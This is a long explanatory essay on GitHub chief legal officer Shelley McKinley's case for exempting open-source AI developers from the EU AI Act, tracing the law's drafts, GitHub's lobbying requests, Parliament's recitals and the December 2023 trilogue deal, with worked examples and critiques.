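# Shelley McKinley on Open-Source Exemptions in the EU AI Act

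## Who Shelley McKinley is and what the AI Act set out to regulate

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer AI in the EU. Open-source developers publish their work under licences that let anyone use, study, change and share it. In 2023 and 2024, Shelley McKinley, chief legal officer of the software company GitHub, argued publicly that the Act should place its duties on the companies that turn AI into products and exempt people who only share open-source components.

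### McKinley's post and GitHub's interest

McKinley joined GitHub in 2021 and still held the post in 2025, according to the Women's Forum's *Shelley McKinley*, a speaker biography from that year. She was also a vice president of Microsoft, GitHub's owner. Her teams handled legal affairs, policy, social impact, accessibility, and trust and safety, which deals with abuse and unlawful material on the site. Before GitHub she ran Microsoft's Technology and Corporate Responsibility organisation, whose programmes ranged from sustainability to human rights and responsible AI, and she had led legal and external affairs teams across Europe. Earlier at Microsoft she worked on Xbox and the HoloLens headset, and before that she was legal counsel at Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons.

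GitHub runs a website where programmers store code, track changes and work on each other's projects. Each project has its own folder, called a repository, which its owner can make public. The site holds tens of millions of open-source projects, according to Tech Brew's *How big new AI regulatory pushes could affect open source* (2024), and the Australian news outlet Capital Brief reported that more than 100 million developers use it.

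Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 and largely left it alone for some years. That changed in August 2025, when Axios' *GitHub CEO to step down* (2025) reported that chief executive Thomas Dohmke was leaving and that Microsoft would not directly replace him. GitHub's leaders would report to Microsoft executives instead. Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) reported that by October 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, was also running developer marketing for all of Microsoft, and GitHub was about 60% of the way through moving to Microsoft's own cloud. McKinley made her statements on the AI Act under the earlier, looser arrangement, though she held her Microsoft title throughout.

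A law on AI matters to a code host because so much AI development happens in public repositories. In a February 2023 speech to policymakers in Brussels, which GitHub published as *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023), Dohmke said that developers were working on the newest AI "in the open" on GitHub. If the law treated uploading AI software as selling a product, developers might have to meet product rules before uploading, and some would stop uploading. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* describes this as the risk of regulating open-source projects "as if they are commercial products".

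But GitHub also sells AI. Its Copilot assistant writes code for programmers, and the Women's Forum credits McKinley with a central role in bringing it to market. A rule that puts the duties on product makers would therefore bind her own employer, which is some evidence that she is sincere. It would also leave GitHub and Microsoft with a large supply of free components whose authors have no regulatory costs, and Microsoft, because of its size, can pay for compliance more easily than most of its competitors. Neither fact settles whether her argument is right, but she made it as an officer of a company with a stake in the outcome.

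### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The Act borrows its basic method from EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a toy or a lift meets certain requirements before selling it. The requirements for an AI system depend mostly on what people will use it for.

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright. These include social scoring, where people are rated by their behaviour or character and then treated badly without justification or in unrelated situations, and scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

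High-risk systems are legal but face the strictest product rules. The Act lists sensitive areas such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure, credit scoring, policing and border control. It also covers AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The company responsible for such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. Before the system reaches the market, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements.

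For some other systems, the Act requires only disclosure. A chatbot's maker has to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake generally has to disclose it. For everything else, such as spam filters, the Act adds almost no requirements. McKinley (2023) wrote in her Fortune commentary, *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence*, that systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, transparency, documentation, oversight and quality before anyone can sell or deploy them, and that these requirements vary with the system and its use. In the adopted Act, the full list applies only to high-risk systems.

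A model like the one behind ChatGPT is hard to sort by use because it can draft a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants. The final Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many different systems. The basic duties are to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. The most capable models carry extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models in this group must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

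This layer departs from the product-safety method by placing duties on whoever makes a general-purpose model, which is usually a part that somebody else builds into a product. The difference matters for open source. Penalties under the law run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned use, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

### The Act's vocabulary in one example

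Suppose a student in Lyon trains a small language model that scores how closely two texts match. The student publishes the model and the code that runs it on GitHub under an open-source licence. A company in Munich downloads both, adds a database and a web page, and sells the result to a hotel chain as a tool that compares CVs with job advertisements and ranks the applicants.

The student's model and code are AI components, meaning parts that somebody can use to build an AI system. A dataset would also be a component. The Munich tool is an AI system because it takes in CVs and produces a ranking that affects who gets an interview. The Act's preamble makes the same distinction, stating that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. Developers call the student, who supplies the code, "upstream" and the company, which uses it, "downstream".

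Under the Act, the Munich company is the provider because it developed the system and offers it under its own name. It placed the system on the market when it first made it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The tool is high-risk because it ranks job applicants, so the company has to do the conformity assessment. If the company had used the tool only to screen its own applicants, it would have put the system into service and would still be the provider. The hotel chain is a deployer, a user with lighter duties.

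So far, the burden falls where McKinley wanted it, and the student has no high-risk duties. The outcome is less reassuring if the story changes slightly.

Even if the student had published the whole applicant-ranking tool, web page included, and charged nothing for it, the Act could still apply, because its definition covers systems that people supply in the course of a commercial activity "whether in return for payment or free of ...". Whether it applied would then depend on whether posting code in a public repository is a commercial activity. GitHub and its partners wanted lawmakers to state in the Act that it is not, as Peter Cihon of GitHub's policy team explained to Tech Brew (2023).

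Or the student's model might have been large and versatile enough to count as a general-purpose model. Duties could then apply to the student's own work, whether or not a company in Munich built anything with it.

Open-source licences normally last forever, and the author cannot revoke them. GitHub defended this feature in 2026, when it joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to California's AI Transparency Act. The student in Lyon did not choose the Munich company as a customer, may never hear of it, and cannot withdraw the model after learning what the company uses it for. A manufacturer who supplies parts under contract usually has some say over who gets them.

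### The making of the law, and who spoke when

EU laws of this kind begin with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from all three then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. The table lists the stages of the AI Act alongside the main interventions by McKinley, GitHub and its partners.

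| Date | The law | McKinley, GitHub and partners |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GitHub begins to speak for open-source developers in the EU debate |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts its position | |
| February 2023 | | Dohmke gives his Brussels speech |
| Spring 2023 | Parliament finishes its deliberations | GitHub and other organisations send a joint letter |
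| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | |
| 17 July 2023 | Trilogue negotiations are under way | McKinley publishes her Fortune commentary |
| July 2023 | | GitHub and five partners publish a policy paper |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a trilogue agreement | |
| March to May 2024 | Parliament and then the Council approve the final text | |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | |
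| 16 September 2024 | | Tech Brew publishes its interview with McKinley |

The AI Act's provisions apply in phases after its entry into force. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide for the Linux Foundation's European arm, gives a timetable running to 2 August 2027.

Little of the material in the table is McKinley's own. The Fortune commentary, at about 800 words, is the only substantial text on the Act that she signed, and it came out while negotiators could still change the wording. The Tech Brew interview came after that point. Only one of its six questions is directly about the European law, although she returned to it when discussing American federal legislation. The rest of the interview is mostly about California and the definition of open-source AI, and Tech Brew edited it for length and clarity.

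A few other sources mention her. Foo (2024), in *GitHub on responsible AI, bridging innovation and regulation*, interviewed her at the Singapore Fintech Festival that November, with the AI Act as part of the background. She told Capital Brief that Australia's rules should be "pro-developer", which fits her European position. OpenForum Europe's *Shelley McKinley*, a profile on its 2022 summit website, has her biography but no text of a talk. GitHub's blog post on the coalition paper is not hers, since it refers to her in the third person, as having recently "outlined lessons for policymakers", probably in the Fortune piece.

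McKinley spoke as a company officer in both Fortune and Tech Brew, so it would be odd to look for a private position that differed from GitHub's. Fortune prints a notice that commentaries express only their authors' opinions, but she signed hers with her job title and wrote "we share Parliament's excitement" about open source. Tech Brew asked her for "GitHub's view".

The details came from different people and organisations. Dohmke gave the speech in Brussels, and GitHub, as a company, sent Parliament its recommendations for an exemption tailored to open source. Six organisations were behind the July 2023 policy paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*: GitHub; Creative Commons, which writes free copyright licences; EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models; Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets; LAION, which publishes training data; and the think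 tank Open Future. The request about commercial activity and public repositories comes from that paper, and Cihon explained it to the press.

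## McKinley's argument that product makers should carry the duties

In the Fortune commentary, the steps of McKinley's argument come in between news of the negotiations and praise for open source. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. AI systems can do real harm, from biased decisions about jobs and education to the spread of misinformation. The law should therefore set requirements that a system has to meet before anyone sells or deploys it.
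2. Open-source developers pioneered some of the tools of responsible AI that the Act draws on. Her examples are model cards and datasheets, short documents that describe what a model or dataset contains, what it can do and where it falls short.
3. Open models bring benefits that the law should protect. Developers have made them efficient enough to run on a phone, extended them to neglected languages and let academics study their inner workings.
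4. Duties written for products do not suit everyone who publishes a model. McKinley raised this about Parliament's new rules for foundation models, its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. She found it unclear how open-source developers, academics and non-profits would comply.
5. So compliance should be the job of those who build open-source components into AI applications. The law should encourage the developers of the components to document their work, without requiring it.

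McKinley's conclusion doesn't follow from her other claims alone, because open-source developers could be useful, careful and short of money and still be the right people to check a model before releasing it. The argument also needs the claim that harm depends mainly on what somebody builds with a model and how they use it, which would make the builder best placed to prevent it. McKinley only hints at this when she writes that requirements vary with the system and its use. GitHub's blog post *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* (2024) makes the claim explicit, arguing that regulation is "better focused on the full AI system" and its uses than on components such as models.

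McKinley called the Act an opportunity to get democratic oversight of AI right, and she wanted the final law to include Parliament's risk-based exemption for people who build AI components in the open. For foundation models, she asked not for an exemption but only that any requirements be "calibrated to model risk level" and possible to implement. This implies that the maker of a model may sometimes have duties, so her position is milder than the one in GitHub's later post.

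McKinley was still defending the exemption in November 2024. In Foo's paraphrase, it frees developers from regulatory burdens unless their code is "deployed in commercial applications". That paraphrase leaves open who carries the burden in that case, but in the Fortune version it is the company that deploys the code.

### Volunteers, a company and a job applicant

The example of the student in Lyon and the company in Munich can test this argument with one change. Suppose that a dozen volunteers trained the hiring tool's language model in their spare time. The hotel chain buys the tool, which then turns out to mark down people with a gap of a year or two in their CVs, most of whom are women.

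The volunteers could have tested their model for general signs of bias, but not this tool, because they had never seen the CVs, the job advertisements or the instructions that the company wrote for the model, and they did not know that anyone would use it for hiring. The company had all of this information and could have run pairs of CVs that differed only in the gap and compared the scores.

The company is also better placed to fix the problem. It can change the instructions, give the model extra training on better examples (fine-tuning), have a person review the rankings, or switch to another model. The volunteers can publish a corrected version, but they cannot make the company install it.

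However, the company may only be able to work around the fault. Models can learn bias from their training data, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) noted that it may be impossible to remove all of it. If the bias came from the training text, the volunteers know more about its origin than the company does, even if they cannot afford to retrain the model.

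The hotel chain pays the company, and the volunteers get nothing. The company can include the cost of compliance in its price, but volunteers who faced the same cost would probably not publish.

McKinley's conclusion looks right in this case, but the case favors her argument because the harm happens in a use that the Act regulates, a company stands between the model and the applicant, and the people who made the model have no money.

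### Harm that does not pass through a product

Someone who wants to write scam emails or look for flaws in a hospital's software can download a model and run it at home. In that case, no company has built the model into an application, so McKinley's rule would leave duties only on the wrongdoer, who is unlikely to comply.

Seger and colleagues made this objection four months after her commentary. They agreed that open-sourcing had so far done more good than harm, in software and in most AI. They were concerned about models that match or outperform people across a broad range of mental tasks. Once a developer publishes such a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its outputs, anyone with some technical skill can remove the safeguards. Deleting one line of code removed the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. More skilled users can fine-tune a model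 to make it more dangerous.

Misuse is also much cheaper than development. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Running it cost at most 6 cents for a 750-word prompt.

The developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model from their sites, which stops many casual users, but determined ones can find another copy, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Downloadable models are also far stronger than they were in 2023. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best ones were less than a year behind the best closed models. Because copies also cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international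 problem.

The developers who train a model can do the most to prevent this kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also cost the model some useful abilities. A company in Munich that downloads the finished model cannot filter the data because the training is already done. OpenAI used some of the newer protective techniques on the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

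GitHub's partial answer is that openness also produces safety work. Its policy specialist Mike Linksvayer expected open source to drive much of the progress in responsible AI, including tools for fairness, Tech Wire Asia reported in *GitHub's vision on AI, open source, and the new frontier of innovation*. But regulators cannot easily pull an open model from the market, according to the same article.

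A stronger answer is based on marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger from models and other tools people already have. If more capable models are already free to download, the volunteers' model adds very little risk. But Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

McKinley's commentary allows for all this, since she asked for foundation-model duties that match the risk. But she did not suggest how much risk should trigger a duty, or who should measure it. Her argument works for the volunteers, but it is incomplete for a model nearly as capable as the best closed ones until somebody sets that threshold.

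### What the downstream company can find out

As the provider of a high-risk system, the Munich company has to check the quality of training data it did not choose. If the volunteers kept poor records, or the group has since broken up, the company may be unable to find out what went into the model. The makers of a model also make choices that are hard to detect afterwards. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) makes this point about values, which creators build into open models through the training data they choose and the way they steer the model's behaviour.

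McKinley proposes voluntary documentation, but her own evidence seems to support a requirement. If open-source developers pioneered model cards and datasheets and already use them, a duty to publish one would add little work. Volunteers cannot manage the rest of the product regime, such as the conformity assessment. Her point about burdens is therefore a good reason to exempt them from most duties, but only a weak one for exempting them from documentation. She could reply that even a small duty carries legal risk, and that a hobbyist who fears a fine may decide not to publish at all.

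The company can also learn a good deal by itself. With the weights on its own computers, it can examine and fine-tune the model and keep applicants' data off outside servers. Suppliers of closed models usually allow much less.

But how much the company can learn depends on what "open" means. Bengio and colleagues write that most models called open source are open-weight, because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and training code. Meta's Llama models also come with restrictive licences.

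Liesenfeld and Dingemanse called such releases "open-washing" in 2024. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises them as saying that companies gain the reputation and users that come with open source without following its norms. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month as McKinley's commentary. Stefano Maffulli, who led the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected that year that Llama 2 was not open source.

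This matters for McKinley's argument because transparency is part of what she offers in return for the exemption. A company that publishes only weights could claim the exemption without telling the Munich firm about the data.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open models themselves. Its members knew that many releases lacked data and code, argued about it, and still found the models useful. Partly open models can therefore support further work, but unlike the Munich company, these hobbyists do not have to prove anything to a regulator.

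A legal definition of open-source AI would help. The Open Source Initiative published one in October 2024, which requires the code, the parameters and information about the data, according to Paris, Moon and Guo (2025). In September, before it came out, McKinley told Tech Brew that the Initiative's work was headed in the right direction and that requiring fully public datasets could have pitfalls. Detailed information about the data may well be enough for the Munich company's purposes. *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence*, a study for the European Commission by Blind, Böhm and colleagues (2021), had already recommended that lawmakers refer to the Initiative's older definition whenever they legislate on open source.

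### The benefits and the €95 billion figure

Later evidence supports most of what McKinley wrote about the benefits of open models. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Bengio and colleagues found that open weights let groups with far less money study and adapt them, for example to minority languages. However, an essay published by the AI Now Institute argues that weights alone bring only some of the benefits of open source, and that the computing power and data needed for large models remain scarce and expensive.

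McKinley also wrote that open source contributed an estimated €95 billion or less to the EU's GDP in 2018 and that the figure would only rise with AI, though she gave no source for that prediction. The estimate matches the top of the range in the study by Blind and colleagues, which covers all kinds of open-source software. The data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so the estimate provides almost no evidence about open AI models.

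Even for software, the number has a narrower meaning than her sentence suggests. Blind and colleagues compared the GDP of EU countries, including the United Kingdom, with the number of people contributing to projects on GitHub between 2000 and 2018. They allowed for capital, employment, research spending and patents. In their model, 1% more contributors went with about 0.06% more GDP. A rise of 10% in contributors therefore gives:

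10 × 0.06% = 0.6% of GDP, and 0.6% of €15.9 trillion ≈ €95 billion

So the €95 billion is the estimated gain from having 10% more contributors, and the total value of open source could be quite different. Repeating the calculation with code changes instead of contributors gives about €63 billion. The study's summary nevertheless presents €65 billion to €95 billion as the economic impact of open source in 2018. The European Commission repeated this claim in its press release *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021), and McKinley followed that official interpretation.

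Another result in the study supports her argument more than the headline figure does. A country's own code contributions were associated with slightly lower GDP, while contributions from the rest of the world were associated with higher GDP. Blind and colleagues' explanation is that the contributors' employers pay for the work and everyone else can use it for free. If they are right, extra costs for contributors could reduce the supply of code that benefits many other people. It is an open question whether the same holds for AI models.

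### Who would get the relief

Volunteers, academics and non-profits publish open-source work, but most contributors are paid for it, according to research that Blind and colleagues cite. In the EU, many of them work for small firms, while in the United States large technology companies contribute most of the code. McKinley's examples of open-source AI work include PyTorch and TensorFlow, which began at Meta and Google respectively. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models. Meta could probably meet product duties that may be impossible for a dozen volunteers.

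Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, raised a related objection a month after her commentary. They found that "open", when applied to AI, is often more an aspiration or marketing term than a technical description. In the *Nature* version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they added that talk of openness often distracts from how few companies dominate large-scale AI, and that powerful actors use it to shape policy.

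Microsoft, GitHub's owner, is still active in that debate. In the summer of 2026, it joined Nvidia and more than 250 other organisations in a letter supporting open-weight AI, according to Slater (2026) in *Supporting Openness & Safety*. Openness has not broken up the market so far. According to research cited in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy.

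If Meta had made the model in the hiring example, it would be less clear who profits. Meta would earn nothing from the sale to the hotel chain, but it could still gain users and a better reputation from releasing the model.

Defenders of open models reply that everyone else gains too. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), which is critical of the leading firms, still finds that competition among them can benefit users of their open models. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that regulators and consumers could use open models to keep corporations in check. That argument concerns future systems with very general abilities and assumes that their owners can reliably control them. Both replies give reasons to want large companies to release models, but neither shows that those companies need an exemption to do so.

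Slater argues that duties should depend on what each party knows and controls, and that "open" should not mean exempt. His main example is a California law of 2025 that requires operating systems to pass a user's age range to apps. The first version seemed to hold responsible even people who had only contributed code to an operating system. Legislators then revised the text to cover finished operating systems and consumer applications but not the components inside them, which is close to what McKinley wanted in Europe. They also exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, change and share it.

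Under Slater's test, the Munich company would be responsible for how its tool ranks applicants. Those who trained the model, whether volunteers or Meta, would be responsible only for what they knew about the model and could have changed before releasing it.

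## What GitHub asked for as the drafts changed

The first draft of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, gave open-source developers little to object to. It sorted AI systems by use and had no separate rules for models. In their joint paper of July 2023, GitHub and its partners read it as leaving components outside the law until somebody built them into a high-risk system. On that reading, the volunteers who trained the hiring tool's language model would have had no duties. Recital 60 said that suppliers of software, pre-trained models and data should cooperate with the companies that use them. But recitals, the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble, help courts interpret the articles and create no duties themselves.

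### The Council brings in general-purpose systems

In May 2022, member states discussed a draft from the French Council presidency with a new category, the general-purpose AI system. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that the definition included systems that reach the market as open-source software. According to a recital in the draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the reason was that many parties contribute to an AI system and the law had to clarify their roles.

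The open-source wording remained in the position the Council adopted in December 2022. The definition covered systems meant for general functions such as translation or question answering, "including as open source software". Article 4a(2) added that the duties applied even if the provider released only a pre-trained model that others would have to fine-tune. The volunteers' model fits this description fairly well. It is hard to say how heavy their duties would have been, because the Council left a later implementing act to specify how the high-risk rules would apply, according to *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

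Google and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, asked lawmakers to reconsider the new category, according to Schranz (2023), *Open-Source AI and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a master's thesis that draws on research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. In September 2022, BSA, a software industry group that Microsoft founded, circulated an open letter asking for general-purpose AI to be left out of the Act. The European Digital SME Alliance urged small companies not to sign, arguing that they would still have the same obligations if the makers of general-purpose AI escaped regulation. The Munich company in the hiring example might well agree, since McKinley's division of duties looks less attractive to downstream companies.

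### GitHub's five requests of October 2022

GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper dated 20 October, answered a Council draft from the previous month. GitHub made five requests:

1. The recitals should say that code and models that cannot produce outputs directly are not AI systems.
2. Sites that host open-source projects should not count as distributors.
3. The exemption for research and development should cover sharing open-source code and AI models.
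4. Lawmakers should delete Article 4a(2), the provision on pre-trained models.
5. The Act should exempt open-source AI systems until somebody puts them into service or markets them as high-risk systems or for payment.

GitHub based the request about code and models on a diagram of six layers of software, from the infrastructure used in training up to the interface. A trained model sits in the middle and cannot do anything without the layers above it. This is technically correct, but it is equally true of a student's small model and the most capable model in the world, and in 2022 GitHub did not propose distinguishing between them.

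The request about distributors protected GitHub itself. Under the Commission's text, a distributor had to check that a high-risk system carried the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU product rules, and came with the required documents. It also had to withdraw or recall systems that broke the rules, or make sure somebody else did. GitHub could hardly do this for millions of repositories, and it compared its role to that of a logistics company that carries parts between businesses. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive offered a precedent. Peter Cihon told Tech Brew, in *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access*, that the directive had been a "wake-up call" for the open-source world, and that its final text treated platforms for open-source collaboration differently from platforms for copyrighted content. The request also served developers, since a host that is liable for projects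 has a reason to remove them.

On Article 4a(2), GitHub argued that fine-tuning is part of development, so a person who publishes a model for others to fine-tune is still doing research and development. It thought the proposed AI Liability Directive would deal with the remaining risk. That directive would have made it easier for injured people to prove their case against the provider of an AI system, giving providers a reason to choose well-documented components. This could work for the hiring tool, but not for misuse at home, where there is no company to sue.

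GitHub's last request included an exemption that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had already proposed on 12 September 2022, in its *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022). Axel Voss was the rapporteur, the member in charge of the text. Under the committee's wording, which appears in Open Future's *JURI opinion includes GPAI but exempts open source AI systems* (2022), the Act would not apply to open-source systems until somebody put them into service or offered them on the market for payment, including payment for technical support.

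GitHub's edits made one part of this text stricter by adding a reference to high-risk systems, so that the law would cover them even without commercial activity. GitHub also wanted the Act to say that open-source developers have no duty to help a company that builds their work into a high-risk product.

Dohmke asked for a broader exemption in Brussels on 3 February 2023. "I believe that open source developers should be exempt from the AI Act," he said, and he wanted the burden to fall on "entities shipping products". GitHub's paper had made the exemption depend on what happens to the software, whereas Dohmke's sentence makes it depend on who wrote it. If the student in Lyon built a complete applicant-ranking tool and supplied it free to a local charity for its own hiring, the Act would apply to the student under the paper's version, because the tool is high-risk and in service, but Dohmke's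 version, taken literally, would exempt the student.

He probably didn't intend a change of policy. The published speech links to the position paper, and GitHub later described the speech as building on its recommendations for a "tailored exemption". But people who heard only the speech would have thought GitHub wanted something simpler and broader than it had asked for in writing.

### Parliament's exemption and its last sentence

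Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Three new recitals in the official text, published by the European Parliament (2023), dealt with open source:

- **Recital 12a** said the Act should not apply to free and open-source AI components unless a provider places them on the market or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system, a banned one or one with disclosure duties.
- **Recital 12b** said that neither developing such components together nor posting them on open repositories counts as placing on the market or putting into service. Signs of a commercial activity could include charging a price, selling technical support, or running a platform through which the provider makes money from other services.
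- **Recital 12c** said that developers of these components should not have to help the companies that use them, though the law should encourage them to publish model and data cards.

Article 2(5e) made the first of these a binding rule but ended with the sentence "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3." Article 28b set out the duties for those models and applied them to open-source releases too.

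This exemption would have covered the student's small text-matching model. The volunteers' language model could easily have been a foundation model, in which case they would have lost the exemption regardless of what anyone built with it. But the text was inconsistent, so they might have kept it. The duties in Article 28b began when a provider made a model available on the market or put it into service, and Recital 12b suggested that posting a model on GitHub was neither. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) pointed out this conflict in May, when the committees in charge adopted the text. It also doubted that the exemption covered much besides components that do nothing by themselves. The free-software group FSFE welcomed the committees' vote in *EU Parliament wants to protect Free Software in AI regulation* (2023) and called on the full Parliament to uphold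 it.

GitHub and its allies had anticipated the problem. Before a vote planned for 26 April, GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, LAION, Open Future, OpenForum Europe and Wikimedia wrote to Voss and three other members of Parliament, in a letter that Open Future published as *AI Act open source exemption*. They accepted that the Act should cover open-source systems that are high-risk or commercially deployed, but asked Parliament to strike the one sentence that denied the exemption to general-purpose models.

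Their main example was a set of language models called Pythia, which EleutherAI had released for research. Article 28b would require providers to register each foundation model in an EU database. Pythia has 16 models, and EleutherAI published 154 versions of each:

16 × 154 = 2,464 registrations

The versions are snapshots of the same model at different stages of its training. Researchers can use them to study, for example, how a model comes to repeat passages from its training data. The letter's figure of "nearly 2500 registrations" depends on counting every snapshot as a separate foundation model. Regulators could have accepted one entry per model, for a total of 16. The example still illustrates well how lawmakers wrote the rules with a company's finished product in mind.

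Parliament kept the exclusion and changed only its wording. However, the draft of 23 March, which the signatories attached to their letter, stated in Article 28 that open-source developers did not have to assist the provider of a high-risk system. Parliament's adopted text dropped that sentence from the article, so the protection appeared only in Recital 12c. Article 2(5e) would still have shielded most makers of small components. But if a company built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, Article 28 required the model's provider to hand over technical documentation and give other reasonable help. The volunteers might have owed this help to the Munich company, which badly needed the information.

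### What the coalition proposed for the trilogues

By July 2023, when McKinley's Fortune commentary asked for foundation-model duties in proportion to risk, GitHub had given up on keeping models out of the law. Its July paper with five partners again made five requests. These included defining "AI component", a term Parliament had used without explanation, and confirming that developers do not fall under the Act by building open-source components together and posting them in public repositories. The coalition also asked lawmakers to create the AI Office that Parliament had proposed and let it work with open-source developers.

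Parliament had exempted research before release, but not testing "in real world conditions", because civil society groups feared companies would use the exemption to run pilot projects on the public. The coalition replied that researchers often put a demonstration of a model online so outsiders can look for faults, and it asked for limited testing of this kind.

The coalition's remaining request was to split Article 28b in two. Baseline duties would apply to every foundation model on the market or in service. Heavier duties would apply only to models that providers offer commercially, or that are in service and exceed a threshold. The table lists the duties, the objections to them and where the coalition proposed to put them.

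| Duty in Parliament's Article 28b | Objection from GitHub and its partners | Proposed for |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, for example with independent experts | Could mean paying outside auditors, although open models are already easy to inspect | All foundation models |
| Check data sources for suitability and bias | None | All |
| Write technical documentation and instructions | None | All |
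| For generative AI: disclose its use, guard against illegal output, summarise copyrighted training data | None in the July paper | All |
| Reach suitable levels of performance, safety and security | None specific | Commercial or above threshold |
| Reduce and log energy use | Volunteers rarely control the computers, so only the owner can measure it | Commercial or above threshold |
| Run a quality management system | Needs a final product to aim at and staff who know the law | Commercial or above threshold |
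| Register the model | Thousands of entries for one research project (April letter) | Commercial or above threshold |
| Keep documentation for ten years | Unclear who would do this in an informal group | Commercial or above threshold |

The objections about quality management and record-keeping are the most convincing. EleutherAI was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and such a group may not exist ten years later. The complaint about auditors is weaker because Parliament's text mentioned independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, and the coalition included that duty in its own baseline.

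McKinley's commentary did not say who should decide when a model is risky enough for extra duties. The coalition's proposal gave that job to the AI Office but did not suggest a numerical threshold. It was also unclear who would have had the baseline duties. These applied to models on the market or in service, and the coalition wanted the law to say that posting open-source components in a repository did not count as either. Unless the definition of "component" excluded foundation models, a developer who only uploaded a foundation model might have avoided even the baseline duties. Creative Commons, in *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising Changes* (2023), nevertheless described the proposal as requiring documentation for all models.

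The exemption also had critics during the trilogues. Muller and Rebrean, in *AIA Trilogue Topics*, saw a risk of open-washing, since nobody had yet defined open-source AI. They also worried about components that look harmless, such as an open dataset that represents some groups badly, which a well-meaning company could use to build a discriminatory system. They doubted that the exemption would help open-source developers commercially. A company with a high-risk product has to show that the whole product complies, so it may avoid components whose makers have done none of the compliance work. The Munich company would then have a reason to buy a closed model, if its supplier offered better records than the volunteers did.

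### The December deal and GitHub's share in it

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards and face no sanctions at first. The three governments wrote in a joint paper that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". GitHub's case for open source relies on much the same premise, but the governments wanted relief for the makers of closed models too.

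Open source remained in dispute until the final hours. Policymakers were concerned because many of Europe's more successful AI start-ups had released open models, Castro (2024) wrote in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*. The last round of talks began at 3pm on 6 December. Negotiators had settled the rules for foundation models and general-purpose AI by the time they paused 22 hours later, Agence Europe reported.

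The deal kept binding duties in two tiers, with extra duties starting at the 10^25 threshold. According to a report quoted in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), the compromise document largely exempted open models below that threshold. Their developers would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

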